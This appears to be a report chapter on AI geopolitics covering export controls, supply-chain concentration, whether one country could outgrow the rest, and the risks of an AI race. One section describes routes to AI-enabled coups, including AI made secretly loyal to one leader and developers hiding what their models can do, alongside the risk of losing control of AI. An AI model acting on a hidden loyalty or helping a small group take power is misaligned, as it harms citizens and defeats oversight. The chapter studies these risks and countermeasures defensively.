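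Enmity in that model cannot exceed 1, so controls can add little to it between rivals that are already very hostile. If enmity starts at 0.8, the same increase in the lead raises safety from 0.25 to at least 0.3, however badly the follower reacts. Controls are more likely to backfire between countries that are still on fairly good terms. Nobody has measured how much the chip controls have changed Chinese leaders' view of an American victory, so we cannot use the formula to determine whether the controls have helped.

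The size of the increase also matters. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a very large compute subsidy to one competitor makes the race safer, but a smaller one often does harm. Export controls also widen the compute gap, by making compute scarcer for the rival. Ahmed forecasts a lag of up to nine months, which would be a modest increase on the six months CAISI measured and far short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants.

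If this result carries over to export controls, leaky controls could be worse for safety than either strict controls or none. They would give China reason to resent the US while leaving Chinese developers close enough to keep racing. Strict controls would avoid that problem, but would improve safety only if American developers used the extra time for precautions, and no US export rule requires them to.

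## How few countries and firms hold advanced AI, and what follows

Export controls slow the follower, and they also leave fewer countries able to build advanced AI. Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all participants' percentage shares. If one country has 65% of a market and another has 35%, the index is

65² + 35² = 4,225 + 1,225 = 5,450.

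A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal participants that would produce the same score, about 1.8 in this example. US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800, equivalent to about 5.6 equal firms.

### Concentration from models to minerals

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the layers of the AI supply chain on this index, using figures available in July 2026.

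| What the index covers | Shares held by | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025 | Firms | Not reported | About 490 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter | Firms | 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Firms | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | About 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Firms | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography machines | Firms | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 |
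| Frontier models released in early 2026 | Countries | Not reported | About 5,539 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

The concentration index for the same kind of model is near 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country because it adds up the squares of the shares. Suppose two countries each release half of all models, and each has ten equal firms. Every firm then has a 5% share, so the index is 20 × 5² = 500 by firm and 2 × 50² = 5,000 by country.

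The figure of 5,539 is provisional because it rests on only 23 models released up to July. The index for 2025 was about 4,000, with Chinese organisations releasing 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones 68. A high index also doesn't show which country has the best models. On OpenRouter, Chinese models had about 66% of activity in July and American ones 33%, so use was highly concentrated by country, but the United States, which had the best models, came second.

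Akimitsu concludes that models are the least concentrated layer and that public debate has focused on the wrong layer. This holds for the models a customer can choose from, but a count of releases gives a modest model the same weight as the most capable one. If three American companies hold the frontier, as Gul describes, and their shares are roughly equal, the concentration index for frontier models is about 3,333 by firm and 10,000 by country. That narrower market is often the relevant one for questions of safety and power. The comparison between layers also mixes units, since the mineral figures are by country and most of the others are by firm. Packaging and lithography are highly concentrated even by firm, however, so the difference in units does not entirely explain their contrast with models.

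Concentration among suppliers restrains the leader as well as its followers. American developers depend on TSMC's packaging and ASML's machines, and chipmakers need small amounts of gallium. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024. Losing the supply would hurt chipmakers more than a price rise, because they could not make their chips without it. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tripling of its price would raise that cost by only 0.2%.

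China's hold on gallium comes from refining capacity rather than geology. Refiners recover the metal as a by-product of aluminium ores, which are common, so other countries could produce it if they built the capacity. Rare earths show a similar pattern, with an index of 5,054 for mining but 8,100 for processing. A government willing to pay for refineries can therefore weaken this kind of chokepoint.

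### How a lead narrows the field

Investors tend to fund the countries and firms that lead. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. They also report that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, the cost rises about 43-fold in three years, and few companies can keep raising enough money to compete.

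*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, notes that frontier AI resembles a natural monopoly, because a model is very expensive to build but costs little to serve to one more customer. The largest developer can spread its costs over the most customers, and it may pull further ahead if its AI also speeds up its research.

Talent is a less certain cause of concentration. A leading country would normally attract researchers, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in 2025 alone. These figures show that fewer specialists are arriving, not that large numbers are leaving, and the country still has most of the leading laboratories.

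Governments can further reduce the number of AI developers. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. If a government merged its country's developers to pool their compute or protect their secrets, one project would replace several. Milder measures, such as the White House Accord, which only six firms signed, also favour established companies, because officials who want quick agreements deal with the few firms they already know.

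Security rules reduce the number of people who can use the strongest models, even if the number of developers stays the same. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Developers also use new models internally for months before release. If AI research speeds up, a delay of the same length will leave outsiders much further behind.

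### What spreads capability

Open-weight models make advanced AI less concentrated, and in China they come from a wide range of companies. Gul cites the food-delivery company Meituan, which released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter. Models from Xiaomi, a company better known for phones, accounted for nearly a fifth of the platform's traffic within a year of its first release.

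Matching older models also gets cheaper quickly. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures Gomes cites. The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls too. Developers could reproduce a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 for less than ten million in 2026. Distillation and published research help other developers catch up sooner.

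More people can therefore use AI of a given quality each year, but the number who can build the best model stays small. Gomes stresses that downloading a model doesn't give a country the means to train its successor. Other states' spending has not yet changed this. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

### Fewer racers, fewer checks

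Concentrating advanced AI among a few developers has advantages for safety. The race models mostly predict less racing with fewer competitors, and inspectors have fewer laboratories to visit. An agreement among three companies is easier to reach and enforce than one among thirty.

If one developer is far ahead, everyone else may lack AI good enough to find faults hidden in its systems. Customers cannot switch to an equal rival, and a government that depends on the developer may hesitate to punish it. One project is also a single point of failure. Gul points out that China would stay near the frontier even if one or two of its companies failed badly.

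A government can avoid part of this tradeoff by separating the right to build AI from the right to use and inspect it. A country with only two developers could still require both to give several independent testers, courts or parliamentary bodies access to their strongest models. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities in this way. The tradeoff remains for the most dangerous capabilities, because each additional group with access could misuse them or have them stolen. Plan A aims to keep many developers at the frontier while limiting how fast they all advance.

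Having several AI developers to buy from makes a government safer from a disloyal supplier, but it also makes it harder for any one developer to restrain that government. In its dispute with Anthropic over the uses of Claude, for example, the US defence department could look for another supplier.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might turn a lead in AI into dominance without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) sets out how, while describing its conclusions as tentative. It starts from the premise that once AI and robots can do all work, a country can invest its output in more workers, which produce more output. Growth then becomes faster as the economy gets larger. In the simplest version, output at time t is

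Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate is then proportional to its size, so one with 60% of world output grows 1.5 times as fast as one with 40%. The formula makes the larger economy infinite at a certain date, which is impossible, so it can describe only a phase of growth. But its share rises well before that date. It is 69% after 60% of the time has passed, 86% after 90% and 98% after 99%.

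The first objection is that artificial general intelligence may not speed up growth significantly. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect it to. If all countries keep growing at the same constant rate, their shares of world output never change and the argument fails.

Trade could also keep one country from outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with each other, they would form the larger economy and grow faster. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

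However, no country makes everything it needs. Forethought replies that a leader with more than half of world output could accept a temporary loss. If the end of trade cut every country's output to a third, their shares of world output would stay the same. But the losses might not be equal. A leader that lost access to ASML's machines or TSMC's factories could lose the industry that had put it ahead. Reducing its dependence gradually would be safer, and would also give others time to respond.

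The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, a published chart of how performance rose with computing time made similar models much easier to build. Physical technology would spread too. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI might direct German workers to build new robots in existing German factories. American companies would compete to sell such services, and the US government would have to block profitable sales to stop them.

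The record so far supports this objection, since China has stayed fairly close behind despite export controls. Secrets could become easier to keep if AI replaced most human researchers, because fewer people could leak them, but rivals could still study the products. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is the most likely to try this, by extending today's chip controls.

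Members of such a bloc might fear being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or binding commitments might hold the bloc together. The problem is smaller for a single country whose government can prevent a breakaway.

Forethought also considers unclaimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the solar system would dominate economically. But taking these resources would make an existing dominance permanent rather than create one, unless a country with only a modest advantage on Earth could take nearly all of them.

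### Could a small group seize power at home?

Even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that advanced AI could remove this check, including in established democracies. It describes three routes, which could reinforce each other.

| Route to power | Objection | Forethought's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader replaces soldiers and officials | Public scrutiny would favour AI that refuses illegal orders | A crisis could rush deployment, and the law is often disputed |
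| The head of a developer makes its AI secretly loyal | This now takes many people's work, so someone would notice | AI could do the work instead, and auditors may have weaker tools |
| A few people alone have AI that can plan, hack and design weapons | Others with similar AI could stop them | Fewer developers may remain, and they can hide what their internal models can do |

All three routes require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published the report. The first two also require governments or armies to deploy it widely. But a coup might not need the whole army, since past plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep the rest from intervening.

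The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview was a mild example of the third route, but OpenAI soon had a model almost as capable. While several developers are this close, none keeps exclusive access for long.

A coup becomes more likely when one AI project is ahead of all others, domestic and foreign. A national lead over China, however large, does not by itself raise this risk, because domestic developers that are level with each other can still expose or resist one another. But a very large national lead would make a coup's consequences worse, since whoever seized the leading country might then dominate the others. With that much control, they could block the sales and leaks that normally spread technology, which would remove the main obstacle to outgrowing the rest of the world.

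Forethought proposes auditing models for secret loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and preventing any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they would still help if they made a coup look hopeless before anyone planned one.

### War, loss of control and concentrated power

Some researchers argue that a race for dominance would bring several of these dangers at once. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from a premise that many supporters of racing accept, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They argue that such a state would face three barriers in turn:

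- War: a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- Loss of control: an advantage over every other army and AI system implies very rapid progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the result.
- Concentrated power: if the state keeps control, the few people in charge gain the same advantage over their own country.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also warn of three dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but theirs are losing the race, war and loss of control. They mention only briefly that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Katzke and Futerman share their concerns about war and loss of control, and are the main source of the argument about concentrated power.

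The risk of war is the most disputed of these. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither nuclear power would lightly attack the other over a seemingly harmless computing project. Some analysts also think countermeasures would protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and visibly accelerating AI progress in one country could alarm the other just as much.

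The dangers share a cause, so they are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence would be decisive, and that a racing state would fail at each of the three barriers 40% of the time if it is decisive and never if it is not. The chance of at least one failure is then 78% if superintelligence is decisive, and 39% overall. Treating the barriers as three independent risks of 20% would give 49%. The overall risk is therefore lower than if the dangers were independent, but the risk is much higher in the case where racing seems most worthwhile.

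Some of these dangers would exist even if no state could gain sudden superiority. Commercial competition alone could lead a developer to lose control of its AI, and a president could misuse obedient AI without having any advantage over China. The case for a preventive war, however, is much weaker if the transition is slower. Katzke and Futerman expect gradual gains to spread across borders, which would prevent any state from getting far ahead. Their argument therefore applies to a race for sudden superiority, not to every attempt to stay a few months ahead.

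A race can raise the risks of war, of losing control of AI, and of people using AI to rule a country, even though one of these disasters can prevent another. A war that destroyed the data centres would stop the project before anyone lost control of the AI, and people who had already lost control of the AI could not use it to rule a country.

A remedy for one danger can worsen another. Strict secrecy makes theft harder, but a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to attack it, and fewer people at home can see what the project's leaders are doing. A longer lead leaves more time for safety work but makes the follower more desperate. Sharing methods of controlling AI has fewer such drawbacks, and Rendall and colleagues compare it to the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

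Katzke and Futerman conclude that the dangers of racing make restraint rational as long as each state trusts the other enough. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a state racing alone gets 2 while the other gets 0, though their table reverses these two payoffs. Under the text's payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a state that believes its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of holding back too.

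In another example, the United States needs to trust China much more. It sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. If war and dictatorship at home raised the total risk of racing to 40%, it would need to be only 60% sure. How good inspections must be therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks its own success would be.

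Rendall and colleagues also doubt that there is a race for superintelligence yet. They find little public evidence that China is trying to build it first, and they note that American sales of H200 chips are hard to reconcile with such a race. They fear that talking about a race could start one.

### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries can only use the AI that others sell or publish. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. The study calls countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with chips suited only to running models the "Compute South", and the rest the "Compute Desert". The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%.

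The American licensing order of June 2026 showed how quickly such countries can lose access. Customers who used Anthropic's models through large cloud companies lost them at the same moment, because the order applied to Anthropic and not to the cloud companies. Some businesses had to stop mid-task, and most had no remedy in their contracts. A supplier's government can also restore access selectively, in return for political concessions. The United Arab Emirates agreed to limit its cooperation with China as part of a deal that gave it American chips.

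The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia still rely on American hardware for AI despite their large budgets. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Emirates has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and that Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion. They conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to building frontier models independently.

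Pooling resources helps, but the European Union's plans show its limits. The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Even five would have fewer processors than the roughly 550,000 in a single American cluster, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Europe would also have to import the processors and pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity. Shared facilities could still give EU members a common reserve of computing power that no foreign company could switch off.

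Smaller countries can protect themselves more cheaply if they stop trying to match the frontier. The table gives Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

| Measure | Cost | What a country gains |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Essential services keep working if foreign access ends |
| Open-weight models adapted to national needs | Less than $10 million per model | AI for languages and fields that global developers neglect |
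| Model testing and staff training | Tens of millions of dollars a year | An independent judgement of foreign models |

Such a reserve would cover much ordinary cyber defence, including sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to fix first. It would be less useful against attackers with frontier models. A country may also be unable to count on new open-weight models. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. China could stop its companies from publishing their best work. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the models they lawfully obtain, along with the hardware to run them.

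Some of these countries have leverage. American developers earn a growing part of their revenue abroad, so cutting off foreign users costs them money. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Together they could ask for guaranteed access to models, which they don't have now, in return for reliable supplies.
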